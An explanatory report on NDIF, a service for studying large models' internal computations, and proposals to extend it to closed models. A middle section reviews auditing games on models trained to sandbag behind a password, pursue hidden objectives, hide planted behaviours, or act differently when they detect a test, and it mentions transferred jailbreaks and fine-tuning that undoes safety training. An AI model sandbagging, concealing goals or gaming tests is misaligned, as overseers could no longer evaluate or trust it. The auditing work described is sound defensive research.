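# Extending the National Deep Inference Fabric from open-weight to proprietary models

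## What is NDIF, and how does a researcher use it to study a model?

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that lets scientists study the internal computations of large AI models while the models run. Inference means using a trained model to produce output text from input text. NDIF keeps large models loaded on its own machines, and a researcher with a laptop can send an experiment to one of these models. The experiment can read the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer and overwrite some of them, so the researcher can see how this affects the answer. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the service, a team at Northeastern University in Boston builds it, and researchers can use it for free.

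NDIF offers only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, sometimes after accepting a licence. It doesn't offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, whose developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the output. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the system, calls the lack of closed models a key limitation.

### Weights, activations, gradients and interventions

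A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. For example, a toy model with four weights might take the number 2 as its input. The first neuron multiplies the input by 3 and gets 6. The second neuron multiplies it by 1 and gets 2. The output step multiplies the first result by 0.5 and the second by −1, then adds them to get a score of 3 − 2 = 1. The model prints "truth" when the score is positive and "lie" when it is negative, so here it prints "truth".

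The weights are 3, 1, 0.5 and −1. Training set these values, they stay the same for every input, and anyone who copies them has the model. The activations, 6 and 2, are the intermediate numbers the model computes for this input, and another input would give different ones.

A gradient is the rate at which a chosen result changes when an activation or a weight changes slightly. Raising the second neuron's activation from 2 to 2.1 lowers the score by 0.1, so the gradient of the score with respect to that activation is −1. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 increases the score from 1 to 1.1, so the gradient with respect to that weight is 1. In a real network these relationships are curved, so a gradient holds only for small changes.

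An intervention changes activations in the middle of a run. If a researcher sets the second neuron to 10, the score becomes 3 − 10 = −7 and the toy prints "lie". The changed answer shows that the neuron affects the output, which the researcher could not tell just from reading that its value was 2 when the toy printed "truth".

Real models have the same parts in much larger numbers. The quick-start example on NDIF's *nnsight* page at the Python Package Index gives the beginning of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GPT-2 splits this text into ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and a single layer computes 768 activations for each token, or 7,680 in all. The model has several such layers, and its final output is a prediction of the next word.

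A commercial API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a company's model, returns only the model's output. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black boxes because users can neither observe nor alter the steps between input and output. Developers have a commercial reason to restrict access, since they want to keep the weights secret. There is also a technical reason, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out. The standard software for serving one model to many customers at high speed provides no access to these steps, even when the model is open. A service that gives researchers this access therefore needed its own software.

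### Who runs it, and what it hosts

Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) made the project public on 2 May 2024. NSF had awarded the university $9 million to build a platform that would show researchers the internal computations of large language models. Academia had no such platform at the time. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern, directs the project. NDIF lists four co-investigators, also at Northeastern, Byron Wallace, Arjun Guha, Jonathan Bell and Carla Brodley, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman as principal software engineer.

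The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, provides NDIF with computing capacity from its Delta system. The people who write the software therefore already belong to a different institution from the host, the organisation that runs the machines that hold the model weights.

NDIF was motivated by a worry that academic research was falling behind the models it was supposed to explain. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, where random guessing scores about 25%. The size gap was also growing: the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large by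 2024. All the papers came from one review's citation list, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Better open models were available at the time, and the team suspects that cost and engineering effort kept researchers from using them.

The list of hosted models changes, because NDIF loads some of them on demand. NDIF's *Get Started* page mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1, a family from Meta, and of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and refers users to a status page for the full list. In late April 2026 the project's home page, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, showed four:

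- Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights
- gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI
- the older GPT-J-6B
- FLUX.1-Schnell, which generates images

The newest list of models is less certain because it comes from a third-party mirror of NDIF's front page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, as it stood in June 2026. It marks the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready, and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", which presumably means quick to load. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

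Anyone can install the software and run it on their own hardware. The NSF-funded machines are for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator, who register for a free key. People who don't want to program can use a web application called Workbench.

### One experiment, from the laptop to the server and back

Researchers write their experiments with nnsight, a Python library that extends PyTorch, the toolkit in which most open models are written. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate it with an edit to three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Slightly condensed, it looks like this:

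```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

llama = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
block = llama.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with llama.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    block.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = llama.output.save()

best = result["logits"][:, -1].argmax()
print(llama.tokenizer.decode(best))
```

The prompt is "The truth is the". In layer 16, the experiment sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token of the prompt (the `-1`). The last two lines look up which next word the model now scores highest. With the edit, the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". This is the toy intervention from above, applied to a model with 8 billion weights. The team includes it to compare programming styles, and a single prompt is thin evidence about how Llama represents truth. The same edit takes six lines in ordinary PyTorch and three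 in nnsight.

The example and the steps below follow the published design of 2024 and 2025. By 23 November 2026, nnsight had reached version 0.8.4. The largest change since that design is that the library accepts any Python code inside a trace, instead of translating the researcher's code into an intervention graph, a list of permitted operations. NDIF (2025) announced this feature in June 2025 with the prerelease of version 0.5. Researchers still write their code in nearly the same way.

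In the third line of the example, nnsight downloads only the model's configuration, not the weights, and uses it to build an empty shell with the name and shape of every layer. A researcher can therefore refer to layer 16 on a laptop far too small to hold the model. The configuration comes from Hugging Face, the website through which most developers distribute open models. If a developer has restricted access to a model under a licence, only users the developer has approved can download its configuration, and NDIF relies on this step as its permission check.

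The indented lines are the trace. In the 2025 design, the library records each operation and how it depends on the others as Python reads these lines, but doesn't run any of the operations yet. On request, it also tests the experiment on dummy arrays that have a shape but no contents, which catches many mistakes before anything goes over the network.

When the trace ends, `remote=True` sends the recorded experiment to NDIF. Without that setting, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine, so researchers can develop a method on a small model and then move to a large one. At NDIF, a front-end server queues the request, and a scheduler passes it to the machines that hold the right model. The largest models do not fit on a single GPU, the type of chip they run on, so NDIF splits their weights into shards and spreads these over many GPUs. Each shard receives the whole experiment, and the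 first one coordinates.

The model then processes the prompt layer by layer. At the point in layer 16 that the researcher specified, the server writes 10 into the three positions and lets the model continue with the altered numbers. If the activations are split across several GPUs, the server first gathers them into one array, then splits them again after the edit. The edit applies only to that run, so the model is unchanged for the next user.

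During the run, the server deletes each intermediate value as soon as no later step needs it, unless the researcher has called `.save()` on it. At the end, the server stores the saved values and notifies the laptop, which downloads them and fills in the variable `result`.

The researcher therefore decides how much data comes back. The example saves the model's complete output, a score for every possible next token at every position in the prompt. Moving the `argmax` step into the trace and saving only its result would have brought back one number. In the GPT-2 example, the researcher can save either one token or the 7,680 activations of a layer. There is little reason to restrict this with an open model, since its weights are public.

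Researchers can get gradients in a similar way. They request a backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back towards the input, and save the gradient of the activation they are studying. For longer experiments, they can combine many runs in a single request, called a session. One of the paper's examples uses a session to train a small add-on to Llama 3.1 70B. The training loop runs on the server, which then returns the finished add-on.

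### One copy for many users

Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* argues for a shared service on the grounds that it is prohibitively expensive for every scientist to run a separate copy of a large network. For example, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, which uses two bytes per weight. A high-end research GPU of the kind the NDIF team had in mind holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights takes at least eleven GPUs, and the computation needs further memory. Ten researchers would need at least 110 GPUs to store a separate copy each, compared with eleven to share one.

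Researchers can share a copy of a model because their experiments are short. A typical intervention on a 70-billion-parameter model keeps the GPUs busy for about two seconds. A researcher who runs one a minute, and spends the rest of the time studying the result, would leave a private copy idle about 97% of the time. An ordinary computing cluster keeps the machine reserved for that researcher even while it is idle, but NDIF can use the time to run the next person's experiment.

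This has a limit, because in the published design many users share one loaded model but their experiments run one after another, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call sequential co-tenancy. They tested it by simulating between 1 and 100 simultaneous users, each of whom sent Llama 3.1 8B a prompt of up to 24 tokens and asked for the output of a random layer. As the number of users grew, the median response time rose roughly linearly and waits became less predictable. The team planned to run several users' experiments together in one batch, which would make response time rise more slowly as users were added.

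### How it compares with a cluster and with Petals

The same paper compares NDIF with the two obvious alternatives. The developers ran the tests themselves, using a standard experiment called activation patching, in which the researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In the paper's example, one prompt names the Colosseum and the other names the Louvre, and both end with "is located in the city of". Copying one activation vector from the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt, at the building's name in an early layer, changes Llama's answer for the Louvre from Paris to Rome.

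To compare NDIF with a cluster, the team patched a batch of 32 sentences on OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters (weights). Both setups used the same type of machine, with four H100 GPUs. On the cluster, the researcher must first load the model into memory, whereas on NDIF it is already loaded. Times are in seconds, and the totals are sums of the published averages.

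| OPT model | Cluster: loading | Cluster: run | Cluster: total | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: run | NDIF: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 350 million | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 3.73 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
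| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 6.40 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.91 | 12.25 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 25.59 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 3.16 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that running a model remotely is faster from about 3 billion parameters upward. NDIF's total time is already 0.28 seconds shorter at 1.3 billion parameters, but that lead is only slightly larger than the reported spread in its set-up time (0.21 seconds), so 3 billion is the safer threshold. At 66 billion parameters, NDIF finishes in about an eighth of the time.

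All of that advantage comes from not having to load the model. The run itself is 0.3 to 0.9 seconds slower on NDIF at every size, which the team attributes mostly to communication between the laptop and the server. Someone who loads a model once and runs many experiments on it would therefore eventually save time by using the cluster. The paper's timings for Llama 3.1 give a rough estimate of when. For the 70-billion-parameter version, loading takes 43.6 seconds on the cluster against 0.7 for set-up on NDIF, and each patching run takes 2.0 seconds against 2.4, so the cluster makes up the difference after about 114 runs. For the 8-billion version, it does so after about eight. These estimates assume that each run is a separate request, which a session avoids, that there is no queue at NDIF, and that the researcher has a machine with enough GPUs. Most academics don't have such a machine for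 the largest models, and for them the memory that sharing saves probably matters more than the time.

Petals, the other alternative, spreads a model over volunteers' computers, each of which holds a few layers. Like NDIF, it lets researchers work without a private copy of the model. Unlike NDIF, it does not run the researcher's code on its servers. For each intervention, a server must send the activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back before the model can continue.

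The team installed private copies of both systems on a server with one GPU and connected to them over a network that carried about 60 megabytes a second. For plain inference the two performed about equally. For activation patching NDIF was much faster, because it patched the activations and computed the difference between the model's scores for two candidate answers on the server, then returned only that difference.

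A batch of 32 sentences of twenty tokens each, in a model with 4,096 activations per token and two bytes per activation, produces about 5.2 megabytes of activations for one layer. Sending them over the test network takes nearly a tenth of a second in each direction, every time the experiment accesses a layer. The 32 score differences that NDIF sends back take up about a hundred bytes. NDIF loses this advantage when a researcher needs the raw activations on their own machine, for instance to train another program on them, because either system then has to transfer the megabytes.

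## What could researchers learn from a closed model's internals that they cannot learn now?

Bau (2024), one of NDIF's founders, writes in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that independent researchers cannot examine the internals of closed models, and that the largest AI systems therefore get too little study from people with different perspectives. Extending NDIF to closed models would help only if researchers can learn something from the internals that they cannot learn from the model's text, and if closed models differ from open ones in ways that matter to the research. The evidence for the first condition is weaker than one might expect.

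### Which studies need which access

Researchers with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets them use its weights, activations and gradients without restriction. In early 2024, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors needed more. The paper also describes an intermediate level, de facto white-box access, in which researchers can run any computation on the model, including ones that use the weights, but cannot copy the weights. A closed model on NDIF would come close to this. The paper isn't independent support for NDIF, because Bau is one of its many authors, and it reviews earlier research instead of reporting new experiments.

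The table below summarizes their classification. Grey-box access gives the researcher limited internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word.

| Kind of study | What the researcher uses | Lowest level of access that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Inputs and outputs | Black-box |
| Attacks developed on an open model, then tried on a closed one | Inputs and outputs | Black-box |
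| Attacks guided by word probabilities | Output probabilities | Grey-box |
| Attacks guided by gradients | Gradients | De facto white-box |
| Attacks that change activations instead of text | Weights or activations | De facto white-box |
| Tracing how a model computes its answer | Weights or activations | De facto white-box |
| Further training to bring out hidden abilities | Fine-tuning | De facto white-box |
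| Checks of the training data, code or methods | Developer's data and documents | None of the above |

Gradients make it much easier to find attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. For a small picture made of 30,000 numbers, a researcher with black-box access can estimate the gradient by changing each number slightly and running the model again, which takes 30,000 runs. A single backward pass computes the whole gradient. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't change by a small amount, so attackers use gradients to choose promising replacement words and then test them.

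For developing such attacks, however, an open model has been a good enough substitute for a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an open model and then found that they also worked on the closed ones.

Casper and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that access to a model's internals can help an auditor rule out a flaw. A finite set of test questions can reveal a flaw but cannot prove its absence. In their example, an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for a pattern. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the model probably does not represent the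 user's politics, and so can't be adapting its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than a set of transcripts that show no pattern, but it depends on the classifier being good enough to find the information if it is there. Casper and colleagues accept that the methods are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box audits as the necessary minimum because they test the actual system and their results match how it behaves in use. They also work for any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

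*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) looked at what researchers use in practice by classifying 66 papers on AI safety and interviewing 12 researchers. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety relied entirely on an API. None of the 25 interpretability papers, which try to explain how models work inside, relied entirely on an API. Fourteen of those 25 studied a model built by the authors' own organisation, nine studied an open model, and two studied a mixture. Almost three quarters of the papers on alignment, which try to make models behave as their users want, involved fine-tuning.

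Access also depended on the researcher's employer. Researchers at companies used their own organisation's model in 26 of 37 papers, while academics did so in one of 18. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said access had determined which projects they could pursue.

Bucknall and Trager nevertheless left activations and gradients off their list of core features for a research API, which includes output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, sets of related models and better information about each model. Their interviewees thought access to internals would be especially valuable for safety evaluation if interpretability methods matured, but disagreed about how likely the methods were to mature.

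### What auditing experiments have found

The most direct way to test these methods is an auditing game, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective to exploit the system that scored it during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. This result doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped. Measuring that requires auditors to attempt the same task with and without access.

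*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) gives a good reason to expect internals to help. A model that uses a secret must represent it somewhere, even if it never states it. In one of the paper's examples, a model refused to reveal a secret about gender while its activations showed strong signals for "female".

Results were much less clear when the team that prepared the models tried to mislead the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors.

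In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, in this case to detect deception. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three harmless ones as sandbagging, mainly because they relied on transcripts and prompting, which the odd habits made misleading. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but habits such as the overuse of double negatives also triggered them.

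In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but fine-tuning was less useful for detecting sandbagging because it sometimes improved the harmless models too. These scores are rough because they come from one team of auditors and five models, and models that sandbag strategically may be harder to restore than password-locked ones.

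Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each run. When it could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

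The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a second model wrote many varied prompts:

- continuing raw text outside the chat format (58.0%)
- writing the user's next message instead of the assistant's (53.2%)
- answering after the auditor had written the start of the reply (51.6%)

Tools that used the internals helped the agent only on some of the models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than without them. One tool, which changed the activations to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

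Internals did make a large difference in individual cases. The agent found one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with a document-trained model. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more readable features, raised this to 8 runs. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

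These results weaken the case for giving auditors access to internals, but they don't support limiting auditors to the access customers have today. A chat service may not let customers continue raw text or write the start of a reply. A developer could give auditors these functions without exposing any activations, which would presumably be much easier to agree on than putting its weights on NDIF. The ranking may also change with a better investigator, because Haiku 4.5 often failed to use what the tools showed it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, for instance, the autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but Haiku 4.5 still asked only generic coding questions.

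All these games used flaws that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The misleading names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", caused most of these errors. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 answers.

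Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to build a prediction task. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions on either of the two open models tested, and the result was the same for agents from three companies. Karvonen had also led the work that introduced activation oracles, one of the tools that did not help.

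They suggest an explanation for the contrast with the games. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't fit the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools often showed both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. For changes that did alter the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output described this connection in only 0.6% of cases.

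The study by Karvonen and colleagues is the strongest evidence so far against reading a model's activations to explain its ordinary behaviour. They excluded interventions because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. The study therefore doesn't test NDIF's main advantage, which is that it lets researchers intervene.

### How far open models can stand in for closed ones

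AuditBench, the sandbagging game and the study by Karvonen and colleagues all used open models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen). Researchers don't need Claude or GPT to develop a better probe or find out whether probes work at all.

Researchers have also left many open models unstudied. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found in their survey that most interpretability papers since early 2023 used weak models, although much better open ones were available. The size of the best open models may explain this, since secrecy can't. A laboratory with high-end GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but a 530-billion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run, spread over several machines. The survey therefore supports NDIF's existing service more than an extension to closed models. If most researchers aren't using the large open models already available, adding a closed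 one may not change much. However, the survey ends in 2024, so it can't show whether NDIF has changed this since.

The size of the gap between open and closed models matters more for some research. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models. One gave the example of telling a model that "x" stands for a certain word and then using "x" in its place. In 2023, GPT-4 could do this easily but the large open models of the time could barely do it, so the researcher saw little point in studying how they did it.

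Open models have improved a great deal since then, and this kind of obstacle is usually temporary. If open models trail closed ones by four months, for example, an ability that first appears in a closed model would reach an open one in less time than most academic projects take. NDIF's users wait longer, since the models it was listing in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. NDIF could shorten this extra wait by hosting newer open models, without asking any developer for secret weights.

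A lag of this kind is a difference in what models can do, usually measured by test scores. Two models with the same score may still differ in how they produce their answers and in what their developers trained them to refuse, hide or prefer. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models from the same version of Llama. The groups of models shared the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how they were trained, but the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the group that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. If the training method makes this much difference within one model, an audit of Llama is a poor guide to what Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety training has done to their models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which NDIF has hosted, lets outsiders study one model that OpenAI trained, but not the models behind ChatGPT.

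A commercial service may filter a model's inputs and outputs, and Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access doesn't let an auditor test the model separately from these filters. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. Researchers may also not know how a model was trained. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had not had this training.

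Some findings also come from companies studying their own models. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the summary in MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they built the Jacobian lens, a tool that measures each activation's average effect on the model's later output across many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The team argues that these concepts work like the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic.

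*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on this work by two neuroscientists, written after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of its authors. Anthropic's report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. Outside experts can influence this research, but these two did so by corresponding with an employee. Anyone with the right skills could try to build a Jacobian lens for an open model, since it needs only activations and gradients. This would show whether that model has a similar workspace, but checking the claim about Claude would still require access to Claude's internals.

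### Questions that only the closed model can answer

The remaining questions are about particular models. One is whether a model behaves well in a safety test because it has detected that it is being tested. An auditor can read this if the model writes it down, but the model may not. Karvonen and colleagues say there may be no clean change to the prompt that would settle the question. They note that in the system cards, or safety reports, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported using interpretability tools to look for unspoken awareness of testing. Anthropic presented most of its examples with caveats because there was no known right answer to compare them with.

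With access to the internals, an outside team could repeat the analysis with its own probes, then suppress the activations that seem to represent "this is a test" and see whether the model still behaves well. A change in behaviour might come from the disturbance itself, as the false confessions in AuditBench suggest, so the team would need to compare it with the effects of other disturbances of the same size. NDIF was designed for this kind of experiment, and no open model can replace Claude in it.

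Researchers could also learn whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. In the sandbagging game, one example was enough to bring back a hidden skill. Both findings come from particular models, and the answer for a new closed model depends on how its developer trained it. An auditor would need to fine-tune that model, or a private copy of part of it, and then test what it can do. Some companies already sell fine-tuning through an API, so NDIF isn't the only way to do this, but their users see only the model's output text.

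Access to a closed model's gradients would also let researchers better test its worst-case behavior. Attacks that transfer from an open model can prove that a closed one has a weakness, but their failure is little evidence that an attacker with the closed model's gradients would also fail. This matters most if the weights might be stolen, because the thief could compute those gradients.

Access to a closed model's internals would still leave some questions unanswered. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a model that replied in Russian to an English prompt because someone had translated the prompts in its training data into English but left the replies in the original language. An interpretability tool had pointed to this cause, though another AI model could also produce this explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. To confirm such an explanation, researchers need to see the training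 data, which a service that runs the finished model doesn't have.

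## What has been proposed for closed models, and has any developer agreed?

There is no public record of a developer making a closed model available through NDIF. Bau described how this could work in a July 2024 memo, two months after Northeastern announced the project, and he and his colleagues have since argued for it in two other documents. The three documents describe more than one plan. In some plans the developer gives its weights to another organisation, and in others it keeps them, which affects how much the developer risks and how independent the research can be.

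### What NDIF's founders have proposed

Bau presents NDIF as a compromise between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights. To show the danger of publishing, he cites Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, which people used to make child sexual abuse material. The company couldn't recall the copies they had downloaded. If researchers study a model on a shared service without receiving a copy, its provider can still update the model when someone discovers a new risk.

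For closed models, Bau envisages a network of several providers that all accept experiments written for nnsight. Some providers would have technical safeguards against theft of the weights. Others would be neutral third parties, trusted by both the model developers and the companies that build products on the models, because such a company may not want to show its data to a developer that could become a competitor. The NSF-funded service would be the first neutral host. He would protect the weights with contracts and with download limits so tight that copying a very large model would take months or years.

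Bau says NSF did not fund this part of the plan. NDIF's charter covers research on large open models, and he expects audits and work with industry to come later, using the same standards. He describes the NSF service as a pilot that commercial or regulatory services could copy. Hosting a closed model on the NSF-funded machines would therefore go beyond the project's initial mission, and NSF would probably have to approve it.

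In their paper on the system, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues instead encourage commercial providers to adopt NDIF's approach "as part of their products". They write that it is "technically feasible" for companies to do this while keeping their weights secret. NDIF would not need to host anything, because the developer would run the service itself and could start from NDIF's server code, which is free to download. The claim that weights can be kept secret this way may well be right, but the paper doesn't test it. Its experiments measure speed on open models and don't include any attempts to steal weights.

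In March 2025, Bau took the idea to the US government, which was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) compares NDIF to the web, where a website's server program stays secret but anyone can read the code it sends to the browser. Under the proposal, a developer would keep its weights and training methods secret, and outsiders could inspect and change the model's computation inside a secure system. The developer could monitor this use and limit downloads. The comparison is imperfect because a model computes its activations from the secret weights, so the activations may reveal something about the weights.

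They also asked for a working group at NIST, the US standards agency, to develop technical standards for such access. A common standard would let a researcher write an experiment once and run it on models from several companies. Otherwise, each developer could choose its own interface and which functions to offer.

### Four possible arrangements

These proposals cover several arrangements. A developer could deposit its weights with NDIF, run an nnsight-compatible service on its own machines, or give the weights to another neutral provider or a cloud company. It could also keep the weights and use NDIF as a relay that checks researchers' credentials and forwards their experiments. None of the three documents explicitly describes the relay, but it combines Bau's neutral intermediary with the idea that developers keep control of their weights.

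The entries below follow from who would run the machines. A contract could change some of them.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the experiments | Who can stop a study | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit with NDIF | The developer and NDIF's host, currently NCSA | NDIF and the host | NDIF or the host; the developer by withdrawing the model | Yes, if NDIF admits them and keeps the same version |
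| Developer-run service | The developer | The developer | The developer | Only if the developer admits them and keeps the same version |
| Another neutral provider or cloud | The developer and that provider | The provider, unless its hardware hides them | The provider; the developer by withdrawing the model | Yes, if the provider admits them and keeps the same version |
| Relay through NDIF | The developer | NDIF and the developer | Either of them | Yes, if NDIF admits them and the developer keeps the same version |

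A deposit gives researchers the most independence, because a developer wouldn't need to know what they were testing. It also requires the most trust from the developer, which would be relying on a university computing centre to protect its most valuable asset. A cloud company may be easier for developers to accept, since OpenAI and Anthropic already run models on machines that belong to Microsoft and Amazon. But Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, so neither is the disinterested party Bau has in mind.

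If the developer runs the service, no other organisation needs a copy of the weights, but researchers lose some of their independence. The developer can read every experiment, including safety tests whose questions should stay secret. It could train the next model on those questions, by accident or on purpose, and the model would then pass the test without being safer. Researchers would also have to trust that the activations they received came from the model they had asked to study. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with remote computing, because the owner of a machine can run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results.

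A relay doesn't solve either problem, since the experiments still run on the developer's machines. Its advantage is that NDIF, rather than the developer, would decide who was qualified to run them. NDIF would also keep a record of each experiment and know if the developer had refused to run one.

### Has anyone adopted it?

In late April 2026, NDIF advertised access to "open-source model internals", and all four models on its home page were open. The June 2026 list also contained only open models. A 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*, describes tools for studying large open-source networks.

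General web searches found no announcement of a closed model on NDIF by December 2026. A model list from December would be stronger evidence, and the searches can't rule out private talks or a developer using NDIF's free server code internally without announcing it. NDIF has hosted OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, but this doesn't count as adoption because OpenAI published the model's weights and NDIF needed no special agreement to use them.

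### The nearest precedents

Anthropic had a system of this kind for its own staff in 2021, years before NDIF existed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the system, Garçon, which lets researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. It runs any code the researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. Garçon shows that a developer can offer remote access to a closed model's internals, at least to its own employees. Opening such a system to outsiders would raise security problems that Anthropic didn't have to solve for Garçon.

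Tinker, a service that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab introduced in October 2025, offers another way to do research on a model without holding its weights. Customers write the training procedure on their own computers, and the company's machines hold the model and run the procedure. Tinker shows that people will pay to work this way, but because it started with open models, it doesn't show that a developer would trust the arrangement with secret weights.

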